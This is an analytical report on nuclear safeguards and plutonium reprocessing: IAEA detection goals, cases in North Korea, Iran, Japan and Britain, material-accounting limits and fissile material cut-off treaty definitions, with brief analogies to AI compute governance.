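INFCIRC/153 gives safeguards the aim of detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in a "timely" way, but it defines neither term. An expert advisory group proposed numbers in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines. It starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA matches the goals to the material as follows:

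| Form of plutonium | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds, or fresh fuel containing plutonium | One to three weeks | One month |
| Irradiated fuel | One to three months | Three months |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, rehearsed with substitute materials, and assembled and tested the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and put the weapon together.

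The goals determine how often inspectors visit, but INFCIRC/153 also limits total inspection effort. Routine inspections may average at most 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. For a plant handling separated plutonium, the limit is at least 450 inspector-days a year and rises with the amount of material.

The IAEA can relax the goals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For those states, it now estimates how long each possible route to a bomb would take and concentrates on those that are short or involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium. The IAEA expects to make no more field visits than before in almost all the states where it has applied the latest version of this method.

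### Are the goals too lax?

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) argues that the significant quantity for plutonium is too large. Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that thinks the quantity should be about one-eighth as large. The group estimates that a state with low technical skill would need 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, while a highly skilled state would need 3 kg. A highly skilled state could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg.

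Cochran finds the one-month goal for detecting diverted plutonium metal "puzzling", since the IAEA thinks a state could turn the metal into bomb parts within ten days. He considers that estimate realistic. In 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he thinks a month is far too short for diplomacy to stop a state that inspectors have caught. A tighter deadline would therefore improve the chance of detecting a diversion in time, but still wouldn't give governments enough time to respond.

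For spent fuel, his argument depends on whether the state can already reprocess it. He cites a study by Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, that concluded a small, crude reprocessing plant could start work four to six months after construction began. The plant could produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later, and then about 5 kg a day by processing one assembly daily. A state that had secretly built such a plant before diverting any fuel could have enough plutonium for a bomb long before the next quarterly inspection. Newly discharged fuel normally needs to cool for months before reprocessing, but most of the assemblies in an old pond have already cooled long enough.

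The significant quantity includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, so the IAEA does not treat it as the minimum amount that can explode. That explains some of the difference from Cochran's figures, but losses would have to be enormous to explain a factor of eight. The agency already assumes, pessimistically, that the state has everything ready, but its one-month detection goal for metal is still several times the conversion time.

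Lowering the significant quantity would also change inspections less at a pond than at a plant full of loose plutonium. If 1 kg were enough, a diverter would need less than one assembly. In the example above, inspectors would have to test 450 assemblies instead of 342 for a 90% chance of finding a single dummy. It would be harder to detect someone taking a fifth of the rods from one assembly, because Cherenkov viewing might not reveal the missing rods.

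The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment argued in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that however small a diversion inspectors can detect in a given period, a state might still collect the same amount by taking longer, although the delay is useful. The office thought that finding hidden facilities probably mattered more than small improvements at declared ones. This is a good reply about where to spend money, but it doesn't justify the 8 kg figure, and it makes the secret reprocessing plant in Cochran's scenario look more important.

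### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in 1992. By then its 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon had been running for six years. The reactor uses natural uranium, graphite and gas cooling, as Calder Hall did, and is well suited to making weapon-grade plutonium. In its first declaration, North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

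Inspectors tested this claim by taking samples of plutonium and waste and wiping surfaces in the reprocessing plant. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate. If $R$ is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time in years since separation is

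$$t = \frac{14.35}{\ln 2}\,\ln(1+R)$$

A ratio of 0.05, for example, means that someone separated the plutonium about a year earlier. Plutonium from a single round of reprocessing should give a single date, but the samples pointed to at least three rounds, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown to inspectors. These results made the declaration very hard to believe, but they couldn't show whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms.

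The IAEA suspected that North Korea was storing reprocessing waste at two sites. In February 1993 it asked to examine them in a "special inspection", which goes beyond routine visits to declared facilities. As the Office of Technology Assessment notes, the agency can't force a state to accept one and can only refer a refusal to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

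Inspectors could also check the past by examining the fuel in the reactor. North Korea said it was still mostly the original load from 1986. But the reactor had a long shutdown in 1989, and foreign governments suspected the operators had replaced much of the fuel then and reprocessed the old rods. Measuring burnup could settle the question, because rods in the reactor since 1986 would have a burnup that matched its whole operating history, while rods loaded in 1989 would have less. Inspectors also needed to know where each rod had been in the reactor, because fuel near the centre burns faster than fuel at the edge.

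The IAEA therefore asked to select about 300 of the roughly 8,000 rods, from known positions, and set them aside for measurement. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without allowing this. The operators worked quickly and mixed the rods, so inspectors could not match them to their positions in the core. In early June Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the United Nations that the agency could no longer establish with enough confidence whether North Korea had diverted fuel in the past.

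Inspectors could still count the 8,000 rods in the pond, which held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, but they had lost the evidence about an earlier load. American intelligence agencies thought that load might have supplied enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Item accounting starts with the first reliable inventory, and knowledge of anything earlier depends on evidence that the operator may be able to destroy. An AI treaty would face a similar problem, since developers would already have years of model outputs that no inspector had recorded.

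In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor. The IAEA watched the rods until December 2002, when North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It then reprocessed the fuel. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA had no access to Yongbyon in 2024 and could not confirm whether the plants there were operating.

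### Safeguards today

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples. It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which can help it look for undeclared activities.

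IAEA inspectors spend little time at each site. A 2020 IAEA brochure reports 13,612 days in the field for 1,314 facilities and other locations, an average of about ten days a year for each. Those places held 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material of all kinds. The IAEA says the amount of material under safeguards has kept growing since then, while the number of field verifications has stayed at about 3,000 a year.

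The most serious recent loss of continuity of knowledge is in Iran, but it mainly concerns uranium. In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's detection goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that a check was overdue (IAEA, 2025). When inspectors return, they will first check whether the old seals are intact and whether any material is missing, the agency's head told reporters in June 2026 (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

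The record is better for Iran's spent power-reactor fuel, which is at Bushehr. The IAEA stopped all checks in Iran on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspectors reached Bushehr on 1 June. The gap of at least 93 days was slightly longer than the three-month goal for irradiated fuel, but the IAEA reported no loss of continuity of knowledge there.

Bushehr was the only site in Iran that inspectors reached in that period. They did not reach the Tehran Research Reactor, a much smaller reactor that also holds irradiated fuel, or a nearby laboratory where Iran experimented with separating plutonium in the 1990s. The IAEA therefore could not confirm whether any reprocessing was going on at either place.

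## Controls on separating plutonium from spent fuel

A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel assemblies and removes the fission products, so inspectors can no longer count whole assemblies and the fuel's radiation no longer deters thieves. Governments have responded with more intensive inspections and rules about which countries may run such plants.

### The radiation barrier and how reprocessing removes it

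In the first years after discharge, an unshielded spent fuel assembly exposes anyone a metre away to thousands of rad an hour (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Without treatment, about 450 rad kills half the people exposed to it, and at 5,000 rad an hour a thief would receive that dose in roughly five minutes. The short-lived fission products decay first, leaving caesium-137 as the main source of radiation. Caesium-137 loses nine-tenths of its strength in a century. By then the dose rate has fallen to about 100 rad an hour, and a thief would take more than four hours to receive the same dose. International guidance on protecting nuclear material from theft counts spent fuel's own radiation as protection only above 100 rad an hour.

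Nearly all reprocessing plants use PUREX (plutonium uranium extraction), a method that began in weapons programmes. Machines behind thick shielding cut up the fuel rods and dissolve the fuel in hot nitric acid. An organic solvent draws the uranium and plutonium out of the acid and leaves the fission products behind. Further steps separate the plutonium from the uranium and turn the plutonium into an oxide powder.

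Plutonium becomes easier to steal at each step of the separation. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that someone would have to divert about 4,000 litres of the first, intensely radioactive solution to obtain 8 kg of plutonium. After the last extraction cycle, 800 litres would be enough, and after the final concentration, 30 to 40 litres would be. The finished powder gives off so little penetrating radiation that workers can handle it through the gloves of a sealed box.

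Separation matters even more than the IAEA's conversion times suggest, because those assume that the state already has a working reprocessing plant. A country without one has to build it first, and others may notice. A country with a store of separated plutonium has already done the hardest part. (Synthetic data has no radiation barrier. Anyone can use a model's output as soon as the model has produced it, so the nearest thing AI has to a demanding industrial step is the training run itself.)

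Engineers have tried to make the plutonium from reprocessing harder to use in weapons. Pochon describes a French process that never produces pure plutonium, only a mixture with uranium, and American variants that leave other radioactive elements in the product. The Japanese plant at Rokkasho also mixes its plutonium with uranium before making powder. These changes may well hinder a terrorist group, but they hinder a government much less. Fresh mixed uranium-plutonium oxide (MOX) isn't highly radioactive, and the chemistry for extracting its plutonium is relatively simple, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, a critical University of Texas study by Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014).

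### Why the books stop balancing

Once the fuel dissolves, inspectors have to measure volumes, concentrations and weights. The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives typical uncertainties for the plutonium at each stage of a modern plant:

| Where the plutonium is | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Spent fuel on arrival (calculated, not measured) | 3% to 10%, sometimes more |
| Dissolved fuel in the input tank | 0.3% to 1.0% |
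| Purified plutonium solution | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Oxide powder, laboratory sample | about 0.2% |
| Oxide powder, radiation counters | under 0.8% |
| Waste | 5% to 25% |

The input tank matters most because it provides the first good measurement of how much plutonium the fuel contains. Waste is hard to measure but normally carries less than 0.5% of the plutonium. In a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the waste could still contain 40 kg, and a 25% error in measuring it would be 10 kg, more than one significant quantity.

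Some plutonium also stays behind as powder that clings to equipment and collects in cracks and corners. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German plant in Karlsruhe where IAEA inspectors discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the analysis missed any plutonium in undissolved particles. The particles passed into the next part of the plant and ended up in the waste, which made the accounts inaccurate in both places.

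At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator cleans out the plant, measures what is there and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,850 kg and ends with 410 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. Five bombs' worth of plutonium seems to be missing, and the cause could be measurement error, powder left in the pipes, a mistake in the records or theft. In other years the MUF may be negative, meaning that the plant measured more plutonium than its records predicted.

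### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

Whether 40 kg is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure. Rokkasho's design capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. If the overall error in the annual balance has a standard deviation of 1%, then

$$\sigma = 0.01 \times 8{,}000\ \text{kg} = 80\ \text{kg}$$

or ten significant quantities. A plant with nothing missing would show a MUF of 40 kg or more in about three years out of ten.

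Inspectors therefore have to choose a level at which to raise the alarm. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, that level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But a loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations:

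$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 80\ \text{kg} \approx 263\ \text{kg}$$

That is almost 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If someone took one, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. To detect an 8 kg loss with the same confidence, the plant would have to keep its measurement error to 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

Published figures for large plants are close to this. Kuperman and colleagues give a detection threshold of 246 kg for a plant reprocessing 800 tonnes a year with a 1% error, which implies slightly less plutonium in the fuel. They also quote Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, as acknowledging that even with an error of 0.7% to 0.8%, the plant would fall far short of the goal of detecting one significant quantity. At 0.7%, the detectable loss is about 184 kg.

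The main difficulty is plant size, because the measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium while the goal is still to detect a loss of 8 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that, with a 1% error, a plant could meet this goal only if it processed no more than about 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year. For larger plants, the IAEA used to accept a goal of 3.3% of annual throughput, which would be 264 kg for Rokkasho. Kuperman and colleagues see this as lowering the standard to match the instruments. The IAEA had dropped the 3.3% goal by 1991, but that did not solve the measurement problem.

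An AI treaty that tried to account for computation would have the same problem with small percentage errors. Roughly 30,000 H100 chips could perform $10^{27}$ FLOP of inference in a year. A 1% error in that total is $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

### What else inspectors can do

One remedy is to draw up the balance more often. A plant that handles 8,000 kg over 200 working days processes 200 kg in a five-day week, so a 1% measurement error is only 2 kg. But the plant can't stop and empty its tanks every week, so someone has to measure the plutonium while it is still inside. THORP, a large British plant, was designed to hold up to 600 kg in process, and a 1% error in measuring that is 6 kg. Estimates cited by the Office of Technology Assessment put the detection limit of this "near-real-time" accounting at roughly 15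 to 30 kg for a large plant, which is far below 263 kg but still two to four significant quantities. Slow theft is also harder to detect than sudden theft, since 8 kg taken over 40 weeks is only 200 grams a week.

Cameras, seals and radiation monitors provide another control, as they do at a storage pond. A diverter has to remove the plutonium from the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts. IAEA inspectors therefore checked Rokkasho's pipes during construction, before concrete and radiation made them inaccessible. Such checks are useful but can't be complete. A large plant has more than 1,000 openings through its shielding, many of them for steam or instruments, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports that IAEA experts admit they can never entirely rule out hidden features.

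Applying these measures at Japan's two reprocessing plants took up 20% of the IAEA's inspection effort in 2008, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The IAEA still has to share the on-site laboratory at Rokkasho with the operator, and Kuperman and colleagues worry that this makes tampering possible.

The disagreement is about how much safeguards other than material accounting add. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group opposed to nuclear power, warns in *Data*, its page on Japan's plutonium stocks, that annual discrepancies too small to worry about could add up to a bomb's worth over several years. It also reports the government's reply that material balances are not the only safeguard. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that judging safeguards by measurement accuracy alone underrates them. But it found the contribution of cameras and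 design checks very difficult to quantify, so nobody can say what the chance of detection at Rokkasho would be.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* concludes that countries should not be allowed to reprocess unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance that they would detect any significant diversion. Defenders of Japan's programme can point out that the IAEA has never accused Japan of withholding access in order to divert plutonium. This is some evidence about Japan's conduct, but weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the accounts would probably look much the same if a few kilograms had gone missing.

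### Tokai and THORP

Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, began operating in 1977. In January 2003 the government acknowledged that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel should have contained. That is about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later the government reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, saying that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal cladding of the fuel rods, and 29 kg had decayed into americium.

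Kuperman and colleagues reasonably ask how anyone could know those amounts so precisely when the plutonium in waste and cladding is so hard to measure. But the original figure of 206 kg was no more certain, because it came from comparing measured plutonium with the reactor operators' calculations, which are commonly wrong by 3% to 10%. A 3% shortfall over a quarter of a century is about what such errors would produce without any theft. The episode gives little reason to suspect Japan, but it shows that a large discrepancy can build up for decades without anyone being able to determine its cause.

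By 1994, a plant making MOX fuel at the same site had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, most of it apparently stuck inside the gloveboxes. The operator could measure this residue only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so inspectors couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public. After a $100 million clean-up, the operator announced in November 1996 that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

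The British case involved an actual leak of plutonium. In 2005 the operator of the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield discovered that a broken pipe had leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or almost 24 significant quantities. The liquid had collected on the floor of a sealed concrete cell, so nobody had stolen it. But the leak had been under way for about eight months before an anomaly appeared in the accounts, and finding the cause took another month.

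Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at THORP. The broken pipe fed one of the tanks where the plant took its first good measurement, so the solution escaped before anyone had measured it. That probably explains why the system missed the leak, but someone diverting plutonium might exploit the same gap. Kuperman and colleagues compare the delay with the one-month detection goal for separated plutonium. The three-month goal for irradiated material seems more appropriate because the solution still contained fission products, but the delay far exceeded that goal too. Still, the operator's safeguards staff noticed the problem before any safety alarm detected it.

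### Supplier restraint after India's test

Because inspection of large plants has these limits, governments have also tried to keep the number of such plants small. The turning point was India's nuclear test in May 1974. India produced the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States, and separated it in its own plant at Trombay. India had not signed the NPT, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion.

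The following year seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first export guidelines in 1978. The guidelines ask members to "exercise restraint" in selling reprocessing and enrichment technology, even to customers who accept safeguards. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea canceled its purchase in 1976 under American pressure, and France withdrew from the Pakistani project in 1978.

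Many developing countries regard this as discrimination, because the NPT promises its members peaceful nuclear technology, yet a group of suppliers decides who may have an important part of it. The Office of Technology Assessment expected similar objections to any scheme that took fuel plants away from non-nuclear-weapon states while nuclear-weapon states kept theirs. Suppliers reply that the right to peaceful nuclear energy doesn't oblige any company to sell particular equipment, and that most countries with reactors manage without reprocessing. This is a reasonable legal argument. But the suppliers weakened their case in 2008 when they exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the rules, from the requirement that customers place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards.

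### American consent rights

The United States has a stronger tool because it attaches conditions to the fuel itself. A 1978 law normally requires its nuclear cooperation agreements to forbid the partner from reprocessing American-supplied fuel, or other fuel that has been in an American-supplied reactor, without American consent. These restrictions apply for as long as the plutonium exists.

Japan found case-by-case approval unacceptable because a power company can't plan a plant costing billions around a permission that a new US president might withhold. An agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to reprocess spent fuel at agreed plants. The agreement has remained in force since that term ended in 2018, but either government can end it with six months' notice. Critics say the United States gave up the chance to object to particular shipments and helped Japan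 build up more plutonium than it could use. Supporters answer that Japan accepted intensive inspection in return and that predictable rules gave it less reason to find other suppliers.

South Korea wanted the same advance consent to reprocess that Japan has, but did not get it (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium*). South Korea sees this as unequal treatment of two allies with similar nuclear industries. It also argues that reprocessing would improve its energy security and help with the spent fuel filling its storage ponds. American officials have traditionally answered that Korea's situation is different because the two Koreas promised each other in 1992 to have no reprocessing or enrichment plants, and a plant in the South would make it harder to demand that the North give up its own. That argument is much weaker now that North Korea has tested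 nuclear weapons six times.

The United States has since changed its policy, saying after a summit in October 2025 that it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. In June 2026, the two governments opened formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula*). By November, delays in South Korea's promised investment in the United States were holding up the nuclear part of those agreements (Ji, 2026, *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*).

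In July 2026 the United States also signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow uranium enrichment there, depending on a two-year study. The next day, President Trump put the deal in doubt by adding the condition that Saudi Arabia establish relations with Israel. Kim notes that South Koreans followed the agreement closely. Consent rights let the United States decide case by case, but a country can cite earlier exceptions to argue for its own.

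### Taking the fuel back

A supplier can also remove the plutonium from the customer's territory. Russia built Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and supplies its fuel, and in 2005 Iran agreed to send the spent fuel back. Iran gets the electricity without keeping a long-term store of plutonium. But the fuel has to cool in Iran before anyone can ship it. If each load stays for five years, a reactor of Bushehr's size always has about a tonne of plutonium on site.

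The usual energy-security objection is that a customer that depends on one country for fuel may lose electricity in a political dispute. Stockpiles of fresh fuel reduce this risk, because a reactor needs new fuel only every year or two. Returning the spent fuel also spares the customer from having to store it as waste.

The harder problem in returning spent fuel is often in the supplier country. The United States took back highly enriched uranium fuel from foreign research reactors for decades, but suspended the policy in 1988 because the policy needed an environmental review. By 1993 some foreign reactors had run out of storage space and faced either closing or having the fuel reprocessed, which American policy was meant to avoid. When shipments resumed, South Carolina sued to stop them. A country that wants to take back fuel from large power reactors would have to persuade its citizens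 to accept far more of it.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers extended the Bushehr approach. Iran promised to send abroad all spent fuel from its present and future power and research reactors. It also promised that for 15 years it would not reprocess spent fuel, build a plant that could do so, or research reprocessing, apart from work on medical isotopes. Iran had long complained that such limits denied it rights other countries had. The negotiators responded with a clause stating that the deal set no precedent for any other state. Opponents in the United States objected that the reprocessing restrictions would expire after 15 years.

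The reprocessing terms of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal caused less dispute than its limits on uranium enrichment, probably because Iran had no reprocessing plant to give up. But they depended on the rest of the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in October 2025 Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

### Plans and stocks in 2026

Countries that reprocess have usually done so for energy security. Pochon explains that today's reactors use only about 5% of the energy in their uranium fuel before the fuel has to be removed. After the 1973 oil crisis, France invested heavily in reprocessing because it hoped to run breeder reactors on the separated plutonium and stop depending on imported uranium. But few breeders were built, uranium stayed cheap, and France closed its largest breeder in 1997.

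France now puts some of its plutonium into MOX fuel for ordinary reactors, but it still holds 90 to 100 tonnes of separated plutonium and about 2,500 tonnes of used MOX with no settled destination. A country worried about its fuel supply could have bought a large reserve of uranium, which is much easier to guard, instead of separating plutonium.

Japan began building Rokkasho in 1993, but the plant has the same difficulty and has not yet opened. Pochon gives 2026 as the latest starting date but doubts that it will ever run. In July 2026 the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, called for a new and more achievable schedule, according to the Saitama Shimbun newspaper's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). In September, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news, described Japan's reprocessing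 policy as lacking a clear way forward.

Japan persists with reprocessing partly for practical reasons. During an oil crisis in 2026, it restarted a reactor at the world's largest nuclear plant while running out of room for spent fuel (Associated Press, *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan’s radioactive*, 2026). Reprocessing would move fuel out of the storage ponds, but it would leave Japan with high-level waste and more plutonium. Japan already owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium, most of it in Britain and France, and the Rokkasho plant at full capacity would separate another 8 tonnes a year. In 2018 the government promised to separate only as much plutonium as its reactors could use, so the plant may have to run well below capacity.

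The United States is reconsidering its opposition to commercial reprocessing, which dates from 1976. A presidential directive suspended reprocessing in 1977, leaving a large new plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, without a purpose. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company has reprocessed commercial fuel in the country since. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to evaluate reprocessing and recycling as part of a new policy on spent fuel, and to make surplus weapons plutonium available to industry as reactor fuel. If American companies start reprocessing, the government will no longer be able to say that it, too, forgoes what it asks other countries to forgo, which has been one of its better answers to the charge of discrimination.

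Pochon estimates that the world reprocesses about 15% of the 10,500 tonnes of fuel that reactors discharge each year. If that fuel is 1% plutonium, reprocessing it would yield around 16 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 2,000 significant quantities. Britain has stopped reprocessing but still has about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, which it decided in January 2025 to immobilise and eventually bury. Britain and France together hold 230 to 240 tonnes. Russia has declared more than 60 tonnes, which brings the civil total to roughly 300 tonnes, or over 37,000 significant quantities. China is building reprocessing plants but stopped publishing its civil stock after its report for 2016.

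## Which step arms control law calls production

Nuclear law uses the word "production" for two different events. In safeguards accounts, production happens when plutonium forms in the reactor fuel. In the main drafts of a treaty to end the making of bomb material, it happens later, when someone separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. Plutonium that is never separated therefore counts as produced only in the safeguards accounts.

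### "Nuclear production" in the accounts

Paragraph 107 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, lists the events that can increase the nuclear material on a site's books: imports, receipts from elsewhere in the country, the return of material that had been exempt from safeguards, and "nuclear production", which means "production of special fissionable material in a reactor". Special fissionable material is the IAEA's term for plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. A state must therefore report up to about 250 kg of nuclear production a year for a large light-water reactor. Inspectors may check the entry, but it has no more legal consequence than an import does.

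The list doesn't include separation. A reprocessing plant receives plutonium in spent fuel and ships it out as powder without changing the amount, apart from losses and measurement errors. At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and report none of it as nuclear production. If production meant separation, the reactor would report none and Rokkasho would report about 8,000 kg a year.

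Each usage suits its purpose. Accountants checking whether plutonium is missing have to count it from when it first exists, while diplomats trying to stop states from building up bomb material care more about when the material becomes usable.

### Three drafts of a cut-off treaty

A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) for nuclear weapons. The new duties would fall mainly on the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, and on India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea if they joined, because the NPT already bars other states from making nuclear weapons.

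The United States' *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006) defines production of plutonium as "To separate any fissile material from fission products in irradiated nuclear material". Raising the share of plutonium-239 by separating isotopes also counts, as does enriching uranium to 20% or more. The draft's definition of fissile material includes plutonium in any mixture, so spent fuel contains fissile material that, in the treaty's terms, nobody has yet produced. On a literal reading, plutonium separated from fuel that left the reactor decades before the treaty would still count as new production.

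France's 2015 draft, *Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons*, is simpler because it covers only "separated plutonium". The plutonium in a power reactor stays outside the treaty until a plant separates it.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) also defines production as separation or enrichment. Under this definition, a power reactor discharging 250 kg of plutonium a year would not be a "production facility", while a shielded laboratory able to extract 0.8 kg a year might be. IPFM's *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* (2009) would still put all civilian fissile material under safeguards, "including in spent fuel".

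IPFM also explains that not every chemical separation would count as production. Americium slowly builds up in the plutonium in old warheads, and a state could still remove it, because doing so would not give the state more plutonium.

### Four definitions of fissile material

A treaty's scope also depends on which materials it defines as fissile. In *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty* (2016), Pavel Podvig, a physicist at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sorts the proposals into four groups.

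| Definition | What it covers | Where inspectors would go | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material | All plutonium, including in spent fuel, and all enriched uranium | Nearly every stage of the fuel cycle, including reactors and spent fuel stores | Mainly hidden plants, above all centrifuge plants |
| Unirradiated direct-use material | Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium and uranium-233 | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, plutonium stores and fuel plants, until the fuel enters a reactor | Plutonium in spent fuel; uranium just below 20% |
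| Intermediate-grade material | Plutonium above a threshold of about 60% to 80% plutonium-239; uranium above about 40% to 60% uranium-235 | Enrichment plants, and reprocessing plants to check the grade of the plutonium | Nearly all plutonium from power reactors; some submarine fuel |
| Weapon-grade material | Plutonium above 90% to 95% plutonium-239; uranium above 90% uranium-235 | The same plants, with less material to follow afterwards | Virtually all civilian plutonium; uranium like that in the Hiroshima bomb |

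A treaty covering all nuclear material would in effect extend the NPT's safeguards to the nuclear-armed states. Of the four definitions, only this one clearly covers plutonium in spent fuel from the start. It would still leave a gap because, as Podvig notes, hidden centrifuge plants are virtually impossible to detect.

The category of unirradiated direct-use material is closest to the French draft, but its boundary is not entirely firm. Podvig argues that direct-use material should count as unirradiated once its radiation no longer meets the IAEA's standard for protecting it from theft. Power-reactor fuel reaches that point after about a century, and its plutonium could then come under the treaty without anyone having separated it.

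The weapon-grade definition covers material that weapons makers actually use. It would also make reprocessing plants easier to inspect. Reprocessing doesn't change the grade, so inspectors could check it in the fuel entering the plant and would not need to account for every kilogram. But states draw the line in different places. According to Podvig, the United States apparently treats plutonium as weapon-grade above 93% plutonium-239, while Russia's position implies 95%, so material at 94% would be covered under the US standard but not the Russian one.

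More seriously, the definition would let a state legally make lower-grade material for bombs. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was enriched to 80%. In *A Treaty on Fissile Materials*, the German arms control researcher Schaper (2010) warns that limiting the treaty to weapon-grade plutonium would leave a "fatal gap", and she makes the same objection to a 90% threshold for uranium. A state could legally enrich uranium to just under 90%, and enriching it the rest of the way would take far less work than starting from reactor fuel. Schaper also expects a new threshold to undermine respect for the categories that IAEA inspectors already use.

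The intermediate-grade definition is a compromise that would exclude plutonium from normal power-reactor fuel but include material only slightly below weapon grade. Podvig cites papers with such proposals, including one that Pellaud wrote for Switzerland in 2006, which is consistent with Pellaud's doubts about reactor-grade plutonium as bomb material. Podvig considers the category largely redundant, because hardly anyone uses plutonium between the two thresholds. For uranium, he doubts that a threshold of 40% to 60% is different enough from 20% to justify replacing a threshold the IAEA has used for decades.

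Any list of materials can also go out of date. Neptunium and americium might work in a bomb, but IAEA safeguards do not formally cover them. Schaper recommends writing the IAEA's definitions into the treaty so that it would adapt automatically when the agency recognised a new danger. That may be too optimistic, because IPFM points out that the IAEA's board can add a material to its list, but each state would have to accept the change before safeguards covered that material there.

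### How much work a narrow definition saves

Defining production as separation is politically attractive. There are hundreds of power reactors but few reprocessing plants, and in 2016 Japan was the only country without nuclear weapons that had any. A government could join the treaty without agreeing that its power stations produce bomb material. Nuclear-armed states would also have to open fewer sites to foreign inspectors, who might otherwise see secret equipment.

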